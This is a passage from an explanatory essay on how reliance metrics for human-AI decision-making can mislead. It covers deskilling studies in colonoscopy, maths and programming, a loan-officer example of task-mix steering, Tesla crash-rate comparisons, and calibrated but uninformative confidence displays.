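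A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the saddle moves to skill 0.8 and delegation 1/9, so a learner as good as the AI can delegate only 11% of tasks before starting to move toward the low-skill state, down from 33%. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the low-skill state, and that any starting point short of perfect skill leads there if the AI is good enough. The final state is less bad with a better AI, though, since an AI with skill 0.8 loses only 0.04 per task.

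The model assumes that practice leads to perfection while the AI stays the same, which guarantees that people without AI perform better in the long run. If practised people levelled off below the AI, the low-skill state could perform better, and the case against it would rest on other grounds, such as having nobody able to take over. The model also assumes that the learner delegates an arbitrary mix of tasks, but the loan officer could keep the small-firm loans she is best at and go on practising those.

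Some of the other assumptions matter less. In one variant, people learn by studying the AI's output, and their skill under full delegation settles at β*a*/(β + λ), where β is the strength of this learning. This is above zero but below *a*, so full delegation is still correct. In another variant, learners misjudge the AI, and overestimating it enlarges the region that leads to low skill. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a guide to what can happen and did not fit it to human data.

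### The enrichment paradox

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a similar model, in which skill grows with practice and fades with delegation, and people delegate more when the AI is better than they are. It adds social pressure, so people delegate partly because others do. The model again has a skilled, independent state and a dependent state in which full reliance is correct.

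Their title refers to a puzzle in ecology, where enriching the food supply can destabilise a population. In their simulations of many individuals, a better AI has a comparable effect on human skill. Average skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's capability is below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The fall is steepest at a capability between about 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the other settings. A manager who upgraded the AI in small steps would see little change in skill for a long time and then a collapse, while reliance scores improved.

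Park and colleagues also argue that dependence is nearly irreversible, because people need some skill to learn more. But under their equation, people recover slowly if the AI disappears altogether. Skill then changes at the rate α(*s* + 0.01)(1 − *s*), where α is the speed of learning, and each gain makes the next one faster. Climbing from zero to 0.5 takes about 4.6/α, roughly four times as long as climbing from 0.25 to 0.5. In the model, people stay dependent mostly because the AI remains available and better than they are.

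The evidence for the threshold is thin. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate in each of four domains by fitting it to one observed decline, so, as they acknowledge, those declines cannot also test the model. Two of them come from the colonoscopy and school mathematics studies described below, so those studies do not count as confirmation. In a more demanding test, the model closely fitted mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 (R² = 0.946), but the technology in that test was internet access, and nearly all the data predate ChatGPT.

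### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The AI draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

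*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system automatically switched on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

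However, the comparison was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thought this increase in workload could explain the decline. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those initial rates were partly due to luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for gastroenterologists, also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, the time doctors spent looking as they drew the camera out, and doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas with or without AI.

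The detection rate with the AI switched on, 25.3%, matters most for reliance metrics. The AI seems to add 2.9 points when compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but the rate is 3.1 points lower than the same doctors achieved before they had the AI. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the pattern matches that of the loan officer, whose results looked better only because the standard of comparison had dropped. A test of whether doctor and AI together did better than the doctor alone would count the AI as a success by the later baseline and a failure by the earlier one.

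Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same loss of skill may have exaggerated AI's benefit in earlier randomised trials, if the doctors in the unaided group had already grown used to AI. According to Zhou, a review of 44 such trials found average detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Zhou thinks the suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the doctors doing the unaided examinations in each trial had used AI before.

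Most reliance metrics would have missed the decline, if only because they could not have been calculated. The doctors saw the AI's boxes as they looked, so they gave no initial answer to compare with a final one, and nobody recorded which boxes they accepted or dismissed. The decline was detected because the AI happened to be switched off on some days of the trial.

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

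| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced group's apparent gain of 4.4 points mostly disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors, because some doctors with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase.

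The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas in Norway the AI was permanently gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once the AI is removed. That would fit an explanation Budzyń and colleagues give for the Polish result, that doctors who expect help become less focused and less motivated. Experts who have stopped looking carefully can start again without the retraining they would need if they had forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

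The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio extends down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Those doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, which some critics say are the ones the AI mainly helps doctors find.

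*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning a result that suggests a hypothesis without establishing it. That seems right. Together, the two colonoscopy studies make a temporary drop in experts' unaided performance plausible but give little support to a permanent one. A temporary drop is still enough to distort a reliance score as long as the AI stays in use.

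### Giving up after fifteen minutes

Experiments on ordinary adults show that unaided performance can fall very quickly. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of them, and the other group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), although a wrong answer carried no penalty.

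Part of that gap was an artefact of excluding anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a threshold that weak participants could easily meet with an AI. The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone a short test before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%.

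The harm was concentrated in people who used the AI to get answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly done this, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the people who had worked alone. The groups had scored similarly on the initial test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those inclined to give up may have been more likely to ask for answers.

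Participants probably did not forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers change how long people feel a problem should take, so working unaided feels like more effort than before. They tested participants immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. A reliance metric, though, does not distinguish unwillingness from inability. If the loan officer enters a careless first answer because she knows the AI will give its own, her measured skill falls, and following the AI looks wiser than it would if she had tried.

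No reliance metric calculated during the session would have shown anything wrong. The researchers had given the AI the solution to each problem, so its answers were reliable. Somebody who typed "answer?" and copied the reply was relying appropriately by any usual definition. The AI gave hardly any wrong advice, so the denominators of the over-reliance rate and relative self-reliance would have been close to zero. The people who relied on the AI most directly would have had the best reliance scores during the experiment but the worst results afterward.

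### Skills that people never acquire

Deskilling means losing a skill one had. Someone who learns a job with an AI at hand may never acquire the skill. Detecting this requires a comparison with people who learned without the AI, because a before-and-after comparison of the same person will show no decline.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) made such a comparison with 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some spent much of their time writing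 questions to the assistant.

As in the fractions experiments, how people used the AI seems to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked for explanations or stuck to conceptual questions, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left the coding or debugging to the AI, and averages ranged from 24% to 39%. These figures are rough, since only 26 people had the AI and each pattern covers a handful of them.

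Accepting the assistant's code during the tasks was sensible because the code was right, and a reliance metric would have scored it as appropriate. But the largest gap in the quiz was on debugging questions, which test whether a programmer can tell that code is wrong and why, the skills needed to overrule an AI. If the same people later worked with an assistant that sometimes made mistakes in Trio, those who had learned less would probably accept more of its errors, but a metric that adjusts to the user's ability could still count their reliance as appropriate.

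In a larger and somewhat longer experiment, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tools for school mathematics with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, as reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

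| | Practice with the AI, compared with control | Later exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils using GPT Tutor did more than twice as well during practice as those who practised alone, but only matched them on the exam. The hints prevented harm without producing any extra learning. The damage therefore depends on design, since both tools ran on GPT-4 but left pupils with different amounts of skill.

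The practice scores would have misled anyone choosing between the options. Pupils scored highest in practice with GPT Tutor, followed by GPT Base and then no AI. The 17% gap appeared only on the exam, when the researchers took the AI away and the GPT Base group scored lowest. A reliance metric would have had the same weakness as the practice scores, since it would have used data from sessions in which pupils had access to the AI.

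Park and colleagues cite the GPT Tutor group as preliminary support for their claim that people who keep practising can recover, but this group had no measurable loss to recover from. The experiment shows that some ways of using an AI avoid the harm, but not whether pupils harmed by GPT Base would have caught up.

Long-term evidence is scarcer. Students generally score higher on homework than in supervised exams, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns against blaming AI for that gap, because the two also differ in format, timing and stakes. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem using data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving points and lines on the screen. Changes in the curriculum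 or in students' ability should affect both kinds, but chatbots should mainly affect word problems.

In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, with no detectable change for ten-year-olds. The time students took in supervised placement tests did not change, so the fall was not due to students becoming quicker at word problems.

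The students had also learned less. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a question right, about 53% would now. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used a chatbot. But it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only the problems a chatbot can read, and in unsupervised tests the odds of a right answer rose by 85%.

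This rise points to a problem for reliance metrics that estimate unaided skill from users' first answers. If people can consult another AI before they answer, their first answers will overstate what they can do alone. A platform that relied on such answers could report that its users were becoming more skilled while they were learning less. Unlike the other studies, this one compares successive groups of students over almost three years. Individual students may not have lost any skill. Later students had practised less before the test, and a study that followed each student from a first test to a second could have missed the change.

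### The half of the loop without evidence

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, delegation lowers skill, which in turn leads to more delegation. All the evidence so far concerns the first effect. None of the studies followed people long enough to see whether losing skill made them rely on the AI more. Chatbot use on ALEKS seems to have grown over the eleven quarters, but chatbots were also improving and spreading, and either would be enough to explain the growth.

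Without that second effect, a user who delegates a steady share of the work loses some skill and then levels off instead of continuing to decline, as in the model's fixed-delegation case. A reliance score can then still detect over-reliance, unless the user has become worse than the AI on every kind of task they can tell apart. None of the studies measured whether users fell that far. Budzyń and colleagues, for example, did not report how many adenomas the AI would have found without a doctor.

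Huang and Vishnoi say that testing the whole loop would require a record of how much people delegate over time, their results on occasional tasks they do alone, and the AI's own results on the same work. Their model predicts that people who start just on either side of the boundary, with almost the same skill and habits, will end up far apart. If they drift towards similar levels instead, the feedback is weaker than the model assumes.

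The doctors, programmers and pupils in these studies lost skill, or failed to gain it, as a by-product of getting help, and nobody was trying to raise a reliance score. But GPT Base and GPT Tutor had different results, so a product team can change how much its users learn by choosing one version of a tool over another.

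## Steering users toward tasks the AI does well

A product team can also raise a reliance score by changing which tasks reach the AI, without affecting its users' skill. Reliance metrics are averages over the tasks that arrive during measurement, so if easy tasks replace hard ones, the average changes even though the AI and the user handle each kind of task as before.

### More personal loans, fewer small firms

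Take the loan officer with her original skill, who is right on 80% of personal loans and 90% of loans to small firms, and who accepts every recommendation. The AI is right on 95% and 70% respectively. If a share *w* of the applications are personal loans, the AI's overall accuracy is

95% × *w* + 70% × (1 − *w*).

With an even split, this comes to 82.5%. If 90% of the applications are personal loans, it rises to 92.5%, although the AI is no better at either kind of application.

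The appropriate reliance level rises too. She and the AI disagree on 23% of personal loans, where she should follow it, and on 34% of small-firm loans, where she should not. The appropriate level is therefore

0.23*w* / (0.23*w* + 0.34(1 − *w*)),

which goes from 40% to 86%.

| Metric | 50% personal loans | 90% personal loans |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 85% | 81% |
| Final accuracy (same as the AI's) | 82.5% | 92.5% |
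| Attainable team accuracy | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Appropriate reliance level | 40% | 86% |
| Reliance above the appropriate level | 60 points | 14 points |
| Final accuracy below attainable accuracy | 10 points | 2 points |
| Reliance loss | 133% | 100% |
| Right answers abandoned, per disagreement | 54% | 26% |
| Adherence above the AI's accuracy | 17.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 100% | 100% |
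| RAIR | 1 | 1 |
| RSR | 0 | 0 |

Final accuracy and adherence above the AI's accuracy both held steady when she lost skill, but they improve when she is steered toward tasks the AI does well. A bank that chose those metrics because deskilling could not distort them would have no protection against a change in the task mix.

RAIR and RSR stay the same only because she treats every case alike. Suppose a colleague with the same skill follows the AI on all personal loans and never on small-firm loans, which is the best available policy. With an even split, the colleague's RSR is 135/155, or 87%. With 90% personal loans, it falls to 27/63, or 43%, because most of the AI errors that the colleague could have corrected are now on personal loans, where following the AI is still the best policy. RAIR rises from 73% to 96%. A team could therefore raise this colleague's RAIR by sending more personal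 loans, but would need to send more small-firm loans to raise RSR.

Calibration error can fall while the most dangerous misjudgement gets worse. If the loan officer uses one estimate of the AI's reliability for all loans, and that estimate rises with the AI's overall accuracy from 82.5% to 92.5%, her average error, measured against the AI's accuracy on each kind of loan, falls from 12.5 points to 4.5. It falls because most loans are now personal, and her estimate for those is off by only 2.5 points. But she now overestimates the AI's accuracy on loans to small firms by 22.5 points, up from 12.5.

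### How a product can change the mix

A lending tool could steer users toward personal loans by opening on that form, suggesting prompts about salaries and mortgages, and putting small-firm loans two menus down. The evidence that such defaults would work is indirect. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. In one study, they made some participants do two tasks with a chatbot and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use the chatbot on two more easy tasks. Those who started with the chatbot used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. Starting people off with the AI may lead them to use it for more easy tasks later, though assigning someone to use a chatbot is a stronger push than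 preselecting a menu option.

Adding very easy tasks improves only some scores. If the loan officer's tool also received 1,000 requests so simple that she and the AI always got them right, the AI's accuracy would rise to 91%, and the amount by which her adherence exceeds that accuracy would halve to about 9 points. But she and the AI would never disagree on those requests, so scores calculated only from disagreements would not change. Extra tasks raise the appropriate reliance level only if the AI gets them right and the user sometimes gets them wrong.

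A product can also make hard tasks slower or more expensive, for example by asking small firms for three years of accounts before the AI will look at them. Minor delays might not deter many people. Participants in the studies by Yu and colleagues expected tasks to take 43 seconds with the chatbot, but the tasks took 86. The chatbot made people about 10 seconds slower on the easy versions than working alone, yet participants who could choose still used it 38% of the time. They used it more on the harder versions (57%), so without steering, these users did not save the AI for the easiest work.

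Selective display is less visible to users, because the tool receives every task but shows its advice on only some. Its effect depends on how the tool chooses which advice to show. If the bank hid the AI's advice on small-firm loans, the loan officer would have to use her own judgement there and would reach the full 92.5% attainable on an even split. Her better score would then reflect a real improvement.

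A tool that shows advice only when the user is likely to accept it can produce a similar score with no benefit. Suppose a colleague of equal skill never changes a first answer, and the tool can predict those answers perfectly. Before the change, the colleague rejects 130 of the AI's 825 right recommendations, an under-reliance rate of 16%. If the tool then shows only the 715 recommendations that match the colleague's answers, acceptance is 100%, under-reliance is zero, and 97% of the decisions made with advice on screen are right. Across all 1,000 applications, the colleague is still right 85% of the time, because the tool has hidden the 130 cases in which its advice would have helped. Someone who also tracked the share of wrong advice accepted would see an odd jump from 11% to 100%, though on only 20 cases.

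### Declining a task openly

Refusing hard requests can be an honest way for a system to show its limits. Researchers call it abstention when a system gives no answer because it is likely to be wrong. If a lending tool told a loan officer, "This model is unreliable on small firms, so please assess this one yourself," she would have accurate information about its reliability, which she could apply to any small-firm recommendations it still made.

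Steering can produce the same reliance score whether the hard tasks go to someone who does them better or are never done. Suppose 500 personal and 500 small-firm applicants come to the bank, and the tool advises on all the personal loans but only 56 of the small-firm ones. Personal loans then make up 90% of the cases it advises on, and decisions made with the AI are 92.5% accurate. If the other 444 applications go to the loan officer, who is right on 90% of them, the bank makes about 914 right decisions out of 1,000, up from 825 when the tool advised on every application. If the bank's website instead discourages those 444 firms from applying, and half of them deserved a loan, the bank gets about 736 right, counting each deserving firm as an error and each of the others as a right decision.

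Openly declining a task differs from steering users away from it because the declined task is still recorded. A tool that does this reports that it gave advice on 56% of applications and sends the rest to someone who can handle them. Steering leaves no record, because a firm that never applied doesn't appear in the bank's data.

### Crash rates when drivers choose the miles

Driver assistance is the best-documented case of a task mix distorting a comparison between people with and without an AI. Tesla sells cars with systems that steer, brake and accelerate under the driver's supervision. Autopilot, the older system, was mainly for freeways, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without these systems. The rate with a system on is an average over the miles that drivers choose to hand over, although it is not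 a reliance score. Reuters (2026) investigated Tesla's safety claims and cited research showing that drivers often avoid such systems in complicated traffic. That is sensible reliance, but it leaves the systems with easier miles and so makes them look safer than they are.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of Autopilot's lower crash rate came from the roads it was used on. In Tesla's reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, the average crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. But a small study of Tesla owners found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles. In a separate study of 3,500 American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off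 the freeway as on it.

If Autopilot's crash rate is *f* on freeways and 2.01*f* elsewhere, and 93% of its miles are on freeways, its overall rate is 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f*, or about 1.07*f*. In the first quarter of 2021 the overall rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, so *f* was about 22.3. Drivers in the larger study did 28% of their miles on freeways. Adjusted to that mix, Autopilot's rate rises to 38.6, while the manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5 because manual driving was already close to it. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Averaged over all eleven quarters, it shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot's adjusted crash rate is higher than the manual rate.

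This estimate is rough because it assumes that the ratio of 2.01 also holds for Teslas on Autopilot, and its figures for road use come from only 25 Teslas, many of them driven around Boston. Some selection probably remains too. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the freeway, which are riskier than staying in lane.

The mix of driving in the comparison group also affects how safe Autopilot looks. The Autopian's *Is Tesla Miscounting Crashes To Make Autopilot Seem Safer?* (2024) describes a second paper by Goodall, which examines how Tesla merged its figures for manual driving with and without active safety features. The merged crash rate would make sense only if people had driven at least 6.3 times as far without the features as with them, but drivers rarely turn them off. Goodall could not establish the reason for the discrepancy, but giving more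 weight to the riskier cars in the comparison group makes Autopilot look safer, just as easier miles do.

Tesla has since published comparisons by type of road. Its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its application for European approval of FSD, covers North American driving from January to October 2025. The crashes below are those severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, and manual driving means a person driving a Tesla with active safety features.

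| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD crashes per million miles | Manual crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |

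FSD has the lower rate on every type of road. Applying its four rates to the mix of roads driven manually reduces the overall difference from 61% to 48%, so the type of road accounts for about a fifth of the gap, a much smaller share than for Autopilot. Tesla's headline figures still combine all roads. Teslarati (2026) reports them as one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD and every 2.2 million miles without.

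The remaining 48% could be a real benefit of driving with FSD, or drivers could be choosing the easier miles on each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre, all of which may influence when people turn FSD on. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), Koopman, who studies autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same objection to an earlier set of figures. Koopman also mentions reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare. If so, the system is abstaining, which is better than continuing when it cannot see. But glare also makes driving harder for the human who takes over, and any crash that follows may be counted as a manual-driving crash. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, whereas the US regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

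None of this shows that Tesla steered drivers toward easy miles to improve its statistics. Drivers decide when to use the system, and recommending Autopilot for freeways was a reasonable precaution. FSD's mix of miles has also been getting harder. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company, reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 safety reports. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's pooled crash rate by about 7%. A company that judged its software by the pooled rate could mistake that increase for a decline in safety.

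Outsiders can rarely make these adjustments themselves. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators complained that the regulator doesn't require companies to report the miles their vehicles travel, and asked it to collect road types and operating conditions too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for the kind of road. Its researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have published separate benchmarks for freeways and surface streets. Waymo's taxis have no driver who could turn the system on only for easy miles, but the company still chooses which cities to serve.

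### Scientists and data-rich topics

Scientists choose their own problems, so AI can change the mix of tasks in a whole field. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model they trained on titles and abstracts identified 310,957 of these as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations.

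To measure how widely the papers ranged, the researchers converted each one into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured the "knowledge extent" of each batch, roughly the diameter of the region it covers. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers had a smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

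Data availability seems to be a major reason. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in data-rich areas and had almost no relation to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority, as one would expect if researchers use AI on the problems it handles well. Anyone who scored their reliance on AI from the resulting papers would probably find it appropriate, because the sample would seldom include questions with too little data for the AI.

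The 4.63% figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers in the same fields, so it does not show that science as a whole has become 4.63% narrower. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, and most of the period predates large language models. Some of the clustering could also come from shared vocabulary, if papers that mention neural networks end up near each other regardless of topic.

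Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, studied over a million papers and reached a more favourable result. They defined a creative paper as one that is both novel and highly cited, and found AI papers 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining established ideas in unusual ways, but papers that adapted AI to a particular problem were more strongly associated with new concepts, which the researchers tracked through new phrases.

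The two findings are compatible because one concerns single papers and the other concerns whole collections. A thousand geologists could each write an unusual paper that pairs a new algorithm with a seismic dataset, while none of them studies a question that lacks a large dataset. Both studies are observational, and researchers who take up AI early may already be more inventive or ambitious.

### Enveloping

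In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) uses "enveloping" for the practice of building a suitable environment around a machine of limited ability. The term comes from robotics, where an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its envelope, a closed box in which the machine only has to spray hot water. Floridi argued that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had become more suitable for them, not because the machines had become intelligent. Fifteen years later, that account understates the progress in the AI itself, but enveloping is still common.

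Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin is a recent example. Former employees told Reuters that staff spent months before the launch filming the streets of a limited zone, labelling its traffic lights and signs, and training the software on particular manoeuvres there. A good safety record in that zone would be real, but it would be weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive in the rest of the city.

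Enveloping is often worthwhile, as with dishwashers. Floridi worried that people may have to adjust to the technology because that is the best or only way to make it work. A Reuters reporter who tried Tesla's robotaxis in Dallas had to do this on three rides, when the car did not stop at the downtown destination, which was inside the advertised service area, and left the reporter about 15 minutes' walk away. A crash rate per mile counts those rides as safe driving and leaves out the walk.

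At the loan officer's bank, steering first harms the small firms that no longer get a proper assessment. The bank also loses the evidence it would need to notice the problem. With an even split, she and the AI disagree on 170 small-firm loans in every 1,000 applications, enough to show that she is the better judge of them. At 90/10 they disagree on only 34, and a manager could easily put the AI's errors down to chance. Scoring her on a fixed set of tasks would reveal the problem, but scoring her on whatever applications arrive will not. She also gets only a fifth as much practice on small firms as before. If her judgement of them fades, the AI may eventually be the better choice for the few small-firm applications that still reach her.

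## Changing the signals by which users judge reliability

A developer can change the reliability signals while the AI, the tasks and the user's skill stay the same. More informative signals help users decide when to rely on the AI. But a developer can also improve a calibration score with signals that carry no information or that mislead users.

### What people go by

The AI's stated confidence is the most direct signal. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were surer of their decisions when the AI stated high certainty. The effect was small, between 0.2 and 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations made no difference to participants' confidence or to how much they reported relying on the AI.

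Language models often convey confidence through wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People gave higher estimates when the answer began with "I am sure" than with "I am not sure", which is sensible if the model's wording reflects its accuracy. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations, structured answers and an assertive tone among the features that lead people to mistake polish for reliability.

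People also judge an AI by the part of its record they have seen. A demonstration of the lending tool would contain an average of one error if it used 20 personal loans, and six if it used 20 small-firm loans. The loan officer's first impression would therefore depend on which loans she saw first and whether she noticed the errors.

### A calibrated display with no information

A confidence display is perfectly calibrated if the AI is right on 70% of the cases marked "70%", on 95% of those marked "95%", and so on. The lending tool could be perfectly calibrated by showing "82.5%", its average accuracy, beside every recommendation, but the loan officer would learn nothing about which recommendations to check. It would be just as well calibrated if it showed "95%" on personal loans and "70%" on small-firm loans, and then she could see where errors were more likely.

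Steyvers and colleagues use two measures that distinguish these displays. Expected calibration error is calibration error with the answers grouped by stated confidence. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, an AUC of 0.5 means confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

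Suppose the loan officer has her original skill but knows only that she is right 85% of the time overall. She follows the AI whenever its displayed confidence is above 85%.

| Shown on personal loans | Shown on small-firm loans | Calibration error | AUC | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.5% | 82.5% | 0 | 0.50 | 85% |
| 95% | 70% | 0 | 0.72 | 92.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 7.5 points | 0.72 | 92.5% |
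| 95% | 95% | 12.5 points | 0.50 | 82.5% |

A team that chose displays by calibration error would prefer the display in the first row to the one in the third, although the third leads to 75 more correct decisions per 1,000. It could cut the third display's error to zero by replacing every figure with the average. Grouping the cases by loan type would expose the constant display, but the analyst would first have to know that loan type matters.

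A good calibration score is weak evidence of how people will use a model's confidence figures. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise figure too much even when calibration is good in aggregate. It also notes that updating a model may change its calibration, so a confidence display that was accurate may become inaccurate.

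A display with a high AUC does not always improve decisions. Steyvers and colleagues tested models whose internal probabilities had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached an AUC of only about 0.6. The researchers then simulated a better display by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's calibration and AUC improved, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

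The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the AI. When they departed from its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. Similarly, a trainee who is right on 60% of all loans would always follow the AI, because every figure in the table above is higher than 60%, and would get 82.5% right with any of the four displays. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can improve on it or pass the case to a person who can.

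*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a theoretical result in which a rational expert who trusts an AI more when its confidence is higher may never decide optimally, even though that confidence is calibrated. This can happen because calibration is an average over all cases, and in the cases where the expert already feels sure, higher AI confidence might go with lower accuracy.

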